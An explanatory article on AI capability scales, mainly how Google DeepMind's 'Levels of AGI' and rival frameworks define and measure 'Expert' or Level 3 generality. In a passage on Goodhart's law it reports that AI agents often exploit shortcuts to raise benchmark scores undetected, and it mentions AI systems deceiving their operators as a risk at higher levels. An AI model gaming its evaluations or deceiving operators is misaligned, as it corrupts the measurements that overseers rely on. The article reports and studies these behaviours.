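# Capability levels for general AI: how "expert level" is defined and measured

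## What a capability level is and what "Level 3" refers to

A capability level is a named or numbered step on a scale that sorts AI systems by what they can do. Most such scales grew out of arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Researchers have never agreed on which people or which tasks that definition covers. A scale with several levels also lets them say more about systems that fall short of AGI than a single threshold does. Several organisations have built such scales, but the numbered levels describe different things on each.

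The phrase "Level 3 generality" usually refers to the third performance level on a scale from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, applied to a system that handles a wide range of tasks. On other scales the number 3 means something else:

- Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, the DeepMind paper, call Level 3 "Expert": at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
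- OpenAI's third stage is "Agents", systems that can take actions, according to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024).
- Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use G.3 for an agent that works across several domains calling on different cognitive abilities.

DeepMind's levels measure how well a system works, OpenAI's measure what kind of thing it does, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's measure how wide a range of tasks it covers. The same product can therefore get very different levels even if the raters agree on what it can do. Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at Level 1, "Emerging", while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3 because it could retrieve information, give advice and translate.

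### Performance and generality

Performance is how well a system does a given task, usually compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a stated performance. The chess engine Stockfish beats every human player but can do nothing else, so its performance is extremely high and its generality is close to zero. A general practitioner handles a much wider range of tasks. In one morning she may examine a rash, adjust a blood-pressure prescription, talk with a patient about depression and send a patient with chest pain to hospital. A dermatologist would do better with the rash and a cardiologist with the chest pain, but neither could easily do all of her morning's work.

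Morris and colleagues grade performance and generality separately, in a table with performance levels in the rows and "narrow" or "general" in the columns. No one can assess a claim that a system is at Level 3 without knowing whether it means narrow or general AI. Narrow systems have already reached Level 3, and Morris and colleagues give the grammar checker Grammarly as an example.

Whether a system counts as general also depends on how well it must perform. If the bar is low enough, any chatbot is general, since it will produce some answer on any subject. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that that year's language models were already AGIs because they could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages and learn tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues replied that a model which writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct does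 not yet perform well enough for its breadth to count. The reply seems right, but it leaves open how high the bar should be, and they concede that individual people are inconsistent across tasks and still generally intelligent.

### Five choices behind every scale

Anyone who builds a capability scale must decide, explicitly or implicitly, what counts as an achievement, which people to compare the AI with, which tasks to test, how to combine the results into one level, and under what conditions to run the test.

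The DeepMind scale measures achievement as a percentile on a task. OpenAI's "Agents" stage depends more on duration and independence. PYMNTS, citing a Bloomberg report, described systems that can spend several days acting on a user's behalf. Some definitions measure economic results instead of ability. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, lists $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world GDP among the proposed markers. Profits are easy to audit, but they depend on prices, law and customers' habits as well as on what the system can do. Morris and colleagues prefer to grade potential, because legal or social obstacles may keep a capable system out of use.

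Whether a system reaches a level can depend on the reference group, the people it is compared with. Fewer than one person in a thousand speaks Finnish, so a second-year student writes Finnish letters better than 99% of humanity, but may not write them better than anyone who does so for a living. The DeepMind rule therefore counts only adults who have the relevant skill, which for English writing means people who are literate and fluent in English. METR uses "AGI" for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work "at an expert level", including months-long projects, but doesn't define "expert" by a percentile.

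A capability level also depends on the task set, the list of tasks that stands in for "general" ability. OpenAI's charter, which METR quotes, uses the phrase "most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues point out that this leaves it unclear where artistic creativity or emotional intelligence fits. Their scale covers non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. They accept that nobody can list everything a general system might do, so they propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Because the tasks change, a Level 3 awarded one year may not mean quite the same as one awarded the next.

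The aggregation rule turns many results into one level, and it does more work than its dull name suggests. Suppose a system scores at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on six tasks out of ten, at the 60th on two, and at the 20th on the last two. This is an uneven profile, far above most people in some places and far below them in others. Here is what the DeepMind rungs would give under five possible rules:

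| Rule | Percentile that counts | Resulting level |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten tasks | about the 75th | 2 |
| Lowest result | 20th | 1 |
| Result reached on at least half the tasks | 99th | 4 |
| Result reached on at least 80% of tasks | 60th | 2 |
| Result reached on at least 90% of tasks | 20th | 1 |

The system is the same in every row. Morris and colleagues require a minimum performance over "most" tasks but don't give a figure for "most". They expect it to be a very high percentage, though probably less than 100%.

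Test conditions, which are easy to overlook, include the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that the same model can make a very different agent depending on its tools and environment. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of evaluation methods, Lassiter and Bent (2026) write that existing evaluations compare agents without allowing for differences in their surrounding software and running costs. One remedy in their survey is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2025. It runs agents through a shared harness on nine benchmarks.

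The human side of the comparison needs the same care. A human baseline is the measured result of a reference group on the same tasks under the same conditions, so someone has to decide whether the accountants in the sample may use a spreadsheet, or an AI system of their own. Morris and colleagues leave this open. They say, for example, that comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety aids is not very informative, because few people now face that choice.

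### Percentiles and the distance between rungs

A person at the 90th percentile of a group does at least as well as 90% of its members, so roughly one member in ten does better. A percentile gives a person's rank but doesn't show how far apart people's scores are. On a test whose scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15, the 50th percentile falls at 100, the 90th at about 119 and the 99th at about 135. Moving from the 90th to the 99th percentile therefore takes about 16 points of score, almost as many as the 19 needed to move from the 50th to the 90th, even though it covers only 9 percentile points instead of 40.

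Capability levels form an ordered scale in this sense: a higher rung means more, and the gaps between rungs have no fixed size. Degrees Celsius, by contrast, have equal steps, so that the rise from 10 to 20 is the same as the rise from 20 to 30. Ordinary arithmetic goes wrong on a scale that is merely ordered. If systems took two years to get from Level 1 to Level 2, it does not follow that Level 3 is two years off, and Morris and colleagues warn that progress between levels may be nonlinear, since a system that acquires the ability to learn new skills might then speed up. (The average in the table above is suspect for the same reason, tempting as the sum is.)

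### Why people want levels

People accept these drawbacks because a shared scale lets a buyer or a regulator compare two models without reading forty test results. It also gives forecasters a defined event to put a date on, whereas people disagree about what would count as AI being "as clever as we are".

Levels can also trigger duties. In 2023, Anthropic published a safety policy that sorts AI systems into "AI Safety Levels", modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, and attaches containment and deployment measures to each. A level of general ability would be poorly suited to triggering such measures. Morris and colleagues note that a system which acquires strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning may be dangerous, and such a system could be at Level 1 overall. Levels are also used in contracts. The $100 billion profit figure in METR's briefing comes from a press report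 on how Microsoft and OpenAI define AGI between themselves.

### The model: levels of driving automation

Morris and colleagues cite as a precedent the driving automation levels from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Axios also compared OpenAI's levels to them. The stated purposes of SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) show the appeal of such levels. They include settling questions of scope for laws and regulations and giving people a shorthand that saves time. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, the US Department of Transportation adopted SAE's definitions and made manufacturers responsible for determining their own vehicles' levels, with the federal road-safety agency reviewing their answers.

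The driving levels grade how work is divided between driver and car, not how well the car drives. At Level 3 the car does all the driving under defined conditions, and a person must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4 the car can bring itself to safety without that person. SAE International wrote in 2021 that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and that they reflect the manufacturer's design intent, since no practical set of tests could verify them conclusively. A Level 5 feature that meets a road it cannot handle does not automatically drop to Level 4. The levels also do not rank systems by how hard they are to build. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. The September revision (SAE International, 2026) has new short descriptions of each level but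 still defines them by expected role rather than actual performance.

Unlike the driving levels, a scale of ability has to be ordered from less ability to more, and placing a model on it requires measurement. If a company calls its model "Expert" and the model fails half the tasks that experts manage, the label is wrong, whatever the company intended. The driving levels were not designed to measure skill, so people's trust in them is no reason to trust a scale of ability.

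The analogy with driving automation does hold in one respect. SAE International says that an accurate description of a driving feature at Levels 1 to 4 must give both its level and its "operational design domain", the roads, speeds and weather it was designed for. Similarly, a description of an AI system as "Level 3" is incomplete unless it also names the tasks at which the system reaches that level.

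### How a test can mislead

Capability levels are based on tests, so they share the tests' faults. A test may have low construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures the ability its makers say it measures. For example, an arithmetic test full of long word problems is partly a reading test. Exams designed for people also rely on the assumption that someone who can answer the questions can do the related work, which may not be true of software. Morris and colleagues want researchers to check that psychological tests are suitable for computing systems before using them that way.

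A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. If three models all get 98%, their order may depend on a few ambiguous questions. A saturated test also can't show whether a system has reached a higher level.

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. For example, teachers whose pay depends on exam results may teach to the test. Lassiter and Bent report a similar problem in AI testing, where agents often exploit shortcuts that raise their benchmark scores and evaluations seldom detect or penalise this. Developers may also have reasons to distort the measure in either direction, since a company may gain from reaching a level that a contract rewards or from staying just below one that brings safety duties.

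## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI: the top tenth of skilled adults

Morris and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind published the Levels of AGI in 2023 and revised the paper in September 2025. They started from nine earlier accounts of AGI. The oldest was Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. One of the newest came from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who suggested that a capable AI should be able to turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 within several months. Morris and colleagues then proposed a table of six performance levels, with examples of narrow and general AI.

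| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none given | calculators, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU and other simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, IBM's Watson | not yet achieved |
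| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | not yet achieved |

SHRDLU was an early program that moved simulated blocks in response to typed English. Mechanical Turk is a website where people do small jobs for pay. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Morris and colleagues say they placed all these examples only approximately.

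In the general column, the names of Levels 1 to 4 all end in "AGI", and Level 5 is "Artificial Superintelligence". The ChatGPT of 2023 is therefore an "Emerging AGI", which may mislead readers who think of AGI as a single threshold. Morris and colleagues also place other definitions of AGI on the scale. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that language models were already AGIs corresponds to Level 1. Many older definitions correspond to Level 2, including that of Shane Legg, a co-author of the paper who helped to popularise the term. The definition in OpenAI's charter, based on economically valuable work, comes closest to Level 4. An "Expert AGI", at Level 3, would therefore be well beyond what many researchers have meant by AGI but short of OpenAI's definition.

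Morris and colleagues expect Expert AGI to bring economic disruption and job losses as machines become able to replace people in one industry after another. They also expect fewer accidents caused by incompetence. They associate the most extreme risks, such as a system deceiving its operators, with Levels 4 and 5. These are forecasts, and Morris and colleagues present no data linking a score at the 90th percentile to any particular effect on jobs.

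Morris and colleagues renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", which they think describes the level better. The threshold remains the 99th percentile. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel still used "Virtuoso" in their 2025 summary of the scale.

### Who counts as a skilled adult

From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles count only adults who have the relevant skill, but there is no stated minimum for how good they must be. In English writing, "Expert" means the top tenth of everyone who is literate and fluent in English, most of whom have never written for a living. Readers could mistake the label for the top tenth of a profession.

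Suppose a country has 10 million fluent writers of English, 50,000 of them professionals. The top tenth is a million people, so a system could reach Level 3 ("Expert") in writing and still be worse than every professional writer in the country. If 2,000 people in the same country can read a brain scan, the top tenth is 200 people, presumably nearly all experienced doctors. "Expert" is a much harder standard for brain scans than for writing because almost nobody learns to read scans casually. A general system's overall level would mix easy and hard standards.

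The bottom and top levels use other comparisons. Level 1 refers to an unskilled person and has no percentile, so it covers a very wide range, from a beginner's performance to just below that of the median skilled adult. Level 5 requires a system to outperform every human. Nobody can test every human, so a practical test would have to use the best performers available. Morris and colleagues put AlphaFold at Level 5 because it predicts protein structures better than the world's top scientists do.

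"Levels of AGI" applies its percentiles loosely when it rates DALL-E 2. It estimates that DALL-E 2 is at Level 3 because its images are better than most people could draw. But Level 3 requires matching the top tenth of people who can draw, which is far harder than beating most people. The rating may still be right, since a lot depends on who counts as able to draw, but the paper's reason doesn't establish it. The paper keeps DALL-E 2 out of Level 4 because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible text.

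Morris and colleagues add that DALL-E 2 might only be "Competent" in practice, because most users found it hard to write prompts that brought out its best work, and skilled users were selling prompts on online marketplaces. It could be at Level 3 with a practised user and at Level 2 with an ordinary one. They conclude that tests should approximate the performance people get in real use, not the best performance possible.

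### The minimum over most tasks

A general system's level is its minimum performance over most tasks. A Competent AGI may therefore be Expert or even Superhuman on some tasks, but an excellent result in one subject can't raise its overall level.

Morris and colleagues applied this rule to the leading chatbots of September 2023. They found the chatbots Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and tasks that required factual accuracy. They therefore rated the chatbots Level 1 overall. They wanted developers to publish each model's levels for different tasks in its documentation, so that buyers and regulators could see where it was weak.

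The September 2025 revision kept the 2023 assessment and its date, and still lists Competent AGI as not yet achieved, so it doesn't show where the models of 2025 or 2026 belong. Kasirzadeh and DeepMind's Gabriel wrote in 2025 that systems from around 2024 reached only the Emerging level on this scale, but they were summarising the scale and reported no new test.

The 2023 rating was the informed judgement of eight researchers about well-known products, not the result of a test. Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark because, they argued, choosing the tasks was too complex and needed people from many organisations and disciplines. Their judgement was probably enough to separate Level 1 from Level 3, since a chatbot that often made arithmetic mistakes was clearly not among the top tenth of skilled adults at most things. It would be less useful for rating a system close to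 a boundary between levels.

### Ten task areas, three pass rules

Morris and colleagues don't say which tasks make up the test, what share of them a system must pass, or whether some are compulsory, so no one can yet calculate a level. They expect the required share to be very high, but in the same paragraph they say that a system can be assumed to have the level if it passes "the majority" of the tasks, which could mean only 51%. They mention a 90% rule, but only as an example of the kind of figure they hesitate to fix.

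The level also depends on how testers divide up the tasks. Suppose a system scores at these percentiles among skilled adults in ten areas: essay writing 99, translation 98, mathematics 97, programming 96, general knowledge 95, legal analysis 93, data analysis 92, tutoring 91, project planning 60 and learning a new skill 20.

Eight of the ten results are at or above the 90th percentile. If the system must reach a level's threshold in a majority of areas, it is at Level 3. If it must do so in at least 90% of areas, it is at Level 2, because only eight results meet the Level 3 threshold but nine are above the 50th percentile. If it must do so in every area, it is at Level 1, because its learning result is at the 20th percentile.

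Now suppose the testers divide mathematics into eleven entries, such as algebra, geometry and statistics, which expands the list from ten entries to twenty. If the system scores at the 97th percentile in each of the eleven, eighteen of the twenty entries are at or above the 90th percentile. That is exactly 90%, so the system moves from Level 2 to Level 3 under the 90% rule, although its abilities haven't changed. If the testers had instead divided learning into eleven entries, with the same poor result in each, only nine of the twenty entries would reach even the 50th percentile, and the system would drop to Level 1 under all three rules.

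| Pass rule | Ten areas | Mathematics split into eleven | Learning split into eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold reached in more than half | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 1 |
| Threshold reached in at least 90% | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 1 |
| Threshold reached in all | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 1 |

This could easily happen without any bad faith. Mathematics problems are quick to write and a computer can mark them, whereas a fair test of learning might take weeks per person. A list to which testers keep adding tasks, as Morris and colleagues propose, would tend to fill up with whatever is cheap to add. They do warn against choosing tasks because they are easy to automate or score. Giving each area a fixed weight, however many entries it contains, would prevent this particular distortion, but someone would still have to decide what the areas are. (DeepMind itself took up that question in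 2026 with a framework of ten mental abilities.)

Compulsory tasks could matter even more than the share. Morris and colleagues describe metacognitive abilities, including learning, as key prerequisites for generality, but leave open whether a system must always pass such tasks. If learning were compulsory, the invented system would be at Level 1 under every rule and with every list, even though it beats nine in ten skilled adults in eight of its ten areas. That seems harsh for such a useful system, but an employee who could never learn a new procedure would be hard to call generally capable, and the general column of the table explicitly includes learning new skills.

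It is also easier to show that a system falls short of a level than to show that it has reached it. Morris and colleagues write that a critic only has to identify tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. Passing the tests doesn't prove that a system has reached the level, because testers can't try every possible task and it might fail one they haven't tried. Morris and colleagues would accept the level "for practical purposes" once any undiscovered failures are likely to be too specialised or unusual to matter.

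Taken literally, the idea that one failure is enough to take away a system's level conflicts with a pass mark below 100%, which allows some failures. The two are compatible if ordinary tasks count for more than specialised ones. Hardly anyone can date a medieval charter from its handwriting, so a system shouldn't lose its level for failing to do so. But most adults can read a bus timetable, and a critic could reasonably reject a system's Level 3 rating because it can't. This approach requires a list of compulsory ordinary tasks, which nobody has written for the DeepMind scale.

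### A second scale, with "Expert" at Level 4

Morris and colleagues published a separate scale for autonomy, also from 0 to 5, which describes how far a system works without a person directing it. For each level, they say which capabilities would probably make that way of working successful.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Capability that makes it likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | none |
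| 1: AI as a Tool | The person controls the task and automates minor parts | Competent Narrow AI |
| 2: AI as a Consultant | The AI has a substantial role, but only when a person calls on it | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: AI as a Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: AI as an Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does parts of the task | Expert AGI |
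| 5: AI as an Agent | The AI works fully autonomously | Exceptional AGI or Artificial Superintelligence |

"Expert" is Level 3 on the capability scale but Level 4 on the autonomy scale, where Level 3 is "Collaborator". A company that advertises "expert-level AI" could mean either capability or autonomy. A tax program that gives better answers than 95% of tax advisers, but only when asked, has Expert capability and Consultant autonomy. A more worrying product would be a mediocre program that runs a client's whole tax return and asks the client for the odd receipt. Its autonomy level would be "AI as an Expert", but its capability might be only Level 1.

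Morris and colleagues say that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels on the autonomy scale but doesn't determine which level people use, since they may prefer less autonomy than the technology allows. For example, learner drivers and driving examiners would still need cars without automation even if fully self-driving cars were common. They also think the three highest autonomy levels may only work well if a system is good at understanding people and can identify when to ask for help. An overall percentile can hide weaknesses in these skills. The risks they list for autonomy Level 4 include mass job losses and "societal-scale ennui".

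According to Lassiter and Bent, Feng and colleagues went further in 2025, arguing that developers can design autonomy independently of capability. A developer can make a strong model get approval at every step, or let a weak one run unsupervised. If so, an agent's skill and the involvement it requires from its user need to be measured separately. Feng and colleagues name each level of their scale after the user's role, which can cause confusion with DeepMind's scale. "Consultant" refers to the user at their Level 3 but to the AI at DeepMind's Level 2.

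### Generality by degrees

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the two columns of the DeepMind table because generality comes in degrees, and they argue that forecasting a system's effects requires knowing how general it is. The label "general" applies equally to a system that handles a third of all office tasks and one that handles nearly all of them. The difference matters to regulators because a fault in a very general system can affect many fields at once, while a fault in a specialised system tends to stay in its own field.

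Their alternative has six grades:

- G.0: the system can't perform a task in any domain.
- G.1: it masters one task, such as a single game, but can't transfer the ability even to closely related ones.
- G.2: it masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games.
- G.3: it works successfully in several domains that call on different abilities, for example language, logic and creativity.
- G.4: it works successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains.
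- G.5: it can do every human cognitive task in every domain.

They place AlphaGo at G.1 and a Waymo self-driving car at G.2, since driving involves several related tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets the same G.3 as the older ChatGPT-3.5, even when it has tools such as control of a web browser. They grade autonomy separately, and the Waymo car, though narrower, gets A.4, above Claude 3.5 Sonnet at A.3 and ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2.

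The objection is valid for the table, although Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which already allows for degrees. The table's two columns discard those degrees. The G scale has the opposite weakness, because it is vague about performance. The name of G.3 refers to "mastery" of several domains, but this is a loose use of the word, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that ChatGPT-3.5 needed people to verify its output and monitor its factual accuracy.

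G.3 also covers a wide range. If there are ten domains, a system that works in two of them and one that works in five both get G.3, and a sixth domain would move the second system to G.4. Counting domains has the same problem as counting tasks, since splitting one domain where a system is strong into several can give it a majority. A label that states both the performance level and the number of domains would be more informative than either alone, such as "at the 90th percentile of skilled adults in six of these ten domains", with the ten domains listed.

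Papers sometimes conflate performance with generality. Lassiter and Bent introduce both scales as five "gradations of generality", although DeepMind's levels measure performance. Morris and colleagues similarly write that a system which passes at a performance level has the associated "level of generality". This may be why people speak of "Level 3 generality", although the DeepMind table has no third level of generality.

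### A scale with numerical gates

Unlike the DeepMind paper, which sets no pass mark, *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) sets numerical thresholds. The name refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they can use. Chojecki scores systems from 0 to 1 on ten axes, including autonomy, generality, planning, memory, tool use, self-revision and economic throughput (how much acceptable work a system does for its cost). To reach a level, a system must clear a threshold on every axis except physical action, which is optional.

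Level 3 on this scale, "Baby AGI", requires at least 0.5 for generality, 0.7 for planning, memory and tool use, 0.75 for autonomy and 0.4 for self-revision. Level 4, "Full AGI", requires 0.9 for generality. The scale also sets conditions on self-improvement. At Level 3, for instance, a system must find and install a new kind of tool on its own and get better results with it, and the improvement must disappear when testers remove the tool.

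A system that never modified itself would not reach Level 2 on Chojecki's scale, whatever its other scores. A fixed model that outperformed 99% of skilled adults at every office task could therefore be at Level 1 on that scale and at Level 4 on DeepMind's, provided it could learn new skills from instructions.

The numbers look firmer than they are. To score generality, Chojecki sorts tasks into families and counts a family as covered if the system's average quality on it meets a threshold. He then rescales the share of covered families between a lower anchor L and an upper anchor U:

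G = (share of families covered − L) / (U − L), with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1.

By default, the lower anchor represents a strong existing system and the upper anchor represents an expert team or the top of the test. With anchors of 0.2 and 0.8, a system that covers 60% of families has a generality score of 0.67, which passes the Level 3 gate of 0.5. With anchors of 0.4 and 1.0, the same system scores 0.33 and fails. Chojecki wants testers to publish the anchors and keep them fixed for the length of a competition. But if testers raise the lower anchor for the next competition because ordinary systems have improved, a system can lose its level even though its performance hasn't changed.

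Chojecki gives no derivation for his thresholds of 0.5 for a Baby AGI and 0.9 for a full one. He calls them defaults, which particular fields may tighten. He also gives self-revision one and a half times the weight of planning in his overall index without explaining why. Evidence that something changes at a threshold could justify it, for example if companies could leave systems unsupervised on a month-long project when they scored above 0.7 in planning, but not when they scored below. He has no such evidence, since he released no test tasks and evaluated no real systems, and he states that the paper's example scores are synthetic. DeepMind's 90th percentile is also a convention, but it refers to people, so a reader can picture what it means before anyone has chosen an anchor.

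Chojecki also proves that a Level 3 system will become superintelligent after using a finite amount of resources, assuming that its rate of self-improvement keeps increasing and that every score below the next threshold keeps rising by at least some fixed rate. A score that rises this way must eventually cross any threshold, so the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. Experiments are needed to test whether real systems would keep improving like that or stall partway.

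### Tiers that mix autonomy, breadth and skill

The physicist Anthony Aguirre took a less formal approach in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his AI policy essay *Keep the Future Human*. He doubts that there is any such thing as "human level", because people vary enormously in their ability at any mental task and AI systems are better at some tasks than others. He still wants names for stages that matter to society, so he divides general-purpose AI into four tiers.

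"Human-competitive" AI performs tasks at an average human level and sometimes above it. His examples are OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5, both from 2024. "Expert-competitive" AI performs most tasks at the level of a human expert, with "significant but limited autonomy". Full AGI autonomously does roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, learns efficiently, and transfers what it has learned. Superintelligence outperforms the combined expertise of humanity.

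The expert-competitive tier is the nearest to DeepMind's Level 3, but it combines requirements for skill (expert level), breadth (most tasks) and autonomy. Keep the Future Human describes such systems as doing independent work of economic value, creating real knowledge and only occasionally making dumb mistakes. This description gives a better picture of what it would be like to employ one than a percentile does. But combining the three requirements makes the label harder to apply to a system whose skill, breadth and autonomy are at different levels. A system with expert skill at most tasks that had to ask permission for every step would meet the skill and breadth requirements but not the autonomy requirement. A system with the same skill that needed no supervision would have more autonomy than the tier describes, but would lack the breadth for full AGI.

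Aguirre sets a much higher bar for full AGI than DeepMind does for most of its AGI levels. He points out that no human has this kind of intelligence, and that matching it would take a large group of top experts. DeepMind's "Competent AGI" only has to match the median skilled adult on most tasks. Two people using these different definitions could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

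His example for the expert tier is OpenAI's o3, which he suggests might qualify if it had suitable tools and supporting software, "at least for mathematics, programming, and some hard sciences". Answers are easiest to check in those subjects, and most expert work is very different. On the DeepMind scale, expert results there would count towards Level 3, but o3 would also need them in law, teaching, management and many other fields to reach Level 3 in the general column.

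## Scoring ten mental abilities against a human sample

Morris and colleagues left their task list open because nobody can write down everything a general system might have to do. A list of mental abilities is much shorter because different tasks draw on the same abilities. A bus driver, a lawyer and a nurse do different jobs, but all pay attention, remember, plan and read other people's moods. Psychologists have been developing tests of such abilities for more than a century.

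Two proposals borrow from that work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems from 0% to 100% on ten abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also lists ten abilities, but proposes comparing a system's results on each with those of a large sample of people. Morris and Legg are among the co-authors of this second paper, which is from Google DeepMind.

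### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues call the abilities "faculties". Eight of them are basic:

- Perception: taking in images, sound and text.
- Generation: producing text, speech, movements or actions on a computer.
- Attention: focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions.
- Learning: acquiring knowledge and skills through experience, study or instruction.
- Memory: storing information and retrieving it later.
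- Reasoning: drawing valid conclusions.
- Metacognition: knowing about one's own thinking, and monitoring and controlling it.
- Executive functions: planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches.

Problem solving and social cognition combine several of the other eight faculties. An appendix breaks the faculties down further. Memory, for instance, includes remembering to buy milk when at the shop and forgetting outdated facts. Perception has an entry for text because language models take in text directly, whereas people have to see or touch it.

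The list describes what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that these ten faculties cover what a highly capable and general system needs. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any of them to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They have theoretical reasons for this, but accept that researchers still need to measure how much each faculty matters in practice.

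### From test results to a profile

Under the proposal, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each mental ability, give the same tasks to people, and then plot the system's results against the people's results.

Burnell and colleagues want each task to target a specific ability and to stay private, so that no developer can train a model on the answers. The tasks should vary in difficulty and format, because a quirk of format can raise or lower a score without any difference in ability. An independent organisation should audit the tasks and the results. People and systems should get the same instructions and tools, and answer in the same way.

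A system's score on each ability is the percentage of people in the sample it outperforms. The ten percentages form a "cognitive profile", which has no overall level.

Burnell and colleagues propose a reference group of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a US high-school diploma, sampled to be demographically representative. They want the sample to capture both the wide range of human ability and the knowledge people usually gain through schooling. The 2023 scale, by contrast, defines "Expert" as the 90th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill.

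The 90th percentile of this sample is a lower bar than the 90th percentile of skilled adults, which the 2023 scale requires for Level 3, "Expert". For example, if 30 people in a sample of 1,000 have trained in bookkeeping and all 30 do better than the other 970, a system at the 90th percentile does worse than every trained bookkeeper. At the 99th percentile, ten of the 30 bookkeepers would still do better than the system, which puts it at the 67th percentile of skilled adults and makes it only "Competent". To be an "Expert", it would have to beat all but three of the 1,000 people, which is the 99.7th percentile of the sample. The difference is smaller for abilities such as attention, which everyone uses and few people train. But a result at the 90th percentile of this sample isn't enough by itself to support a claim to Level 3.

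Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median in all ten faculties as able to match at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median in all ten, so such a system would be a better all-rounder than most people in the sample. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. The true share depends on correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves, the share would be about one in eleven.

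A system at the 99th percentile in every faculty could match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues would still want to examine such a system further, since no practical sample captures the full scope of human ability. They considered requiring a system to match the best person on each faculty, but the uncertainty in a maximum score is hard to estimate.

They leave open how to combine several tasks into one faculty score. Testers could simply aggregate the results or use an item-response model, a statistical method that allows for the difficulty of each task. Either way, they want an estimate of uncertainty with every score, and they name three main sources of it:

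- Task quality: badly worded prompts or a narrow range of tasks make the results less informative.
- Construct validity: a task may not isolate the faculty it is supposed to test, or the model may have seen the answers in training.
- Randomness: the same system can give wildly different results when it repeats a task, especially one with many steps.

If repeated runs placed a system anywhere between the 45th and 60th percentiles for attention, nobody could say whether it was above the human median.

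### What the Kaggle competition produced

Burnell and colleagues think existing benchmarks are useful for measuring problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but they see large gaps in the coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are also public, so models may have trained on them.

Google therefore launched a competition on Kaggle, its website for data-science contests. According to the launch announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to design tests of those four faculties or of executive functions, and could try their tests on a range of leading models. The prizes totaled $200,000, with two awards of $10,000 for each of the five faculties and four grand prizes of $25,000.

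In *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, Lothian (2026) describes the problem entrants had to solve. General benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, so it is hard to tell whether a model has solved a new problem or matched it to something in its training data. Lothian entered the executive functions track. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by a blogger called zxsimon, explains how he and a partner won a prize in the same track with Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games.

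In the farm games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, and a good player changes strategy. In one game, Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It kept building even after writing that this had been a critical mistake.

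In the battle games, three creatures fight three others, and the player has to discover which creature is strong against which. Qwen3-30B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, found an ideal match on its third turn but used later turns to recheck worse ones. It only committed to a plan around turn 13, when the game reversed the creatures' strengths, and it didn't explore again. zxsimon interprets this as a lack of working memory and flexibility.

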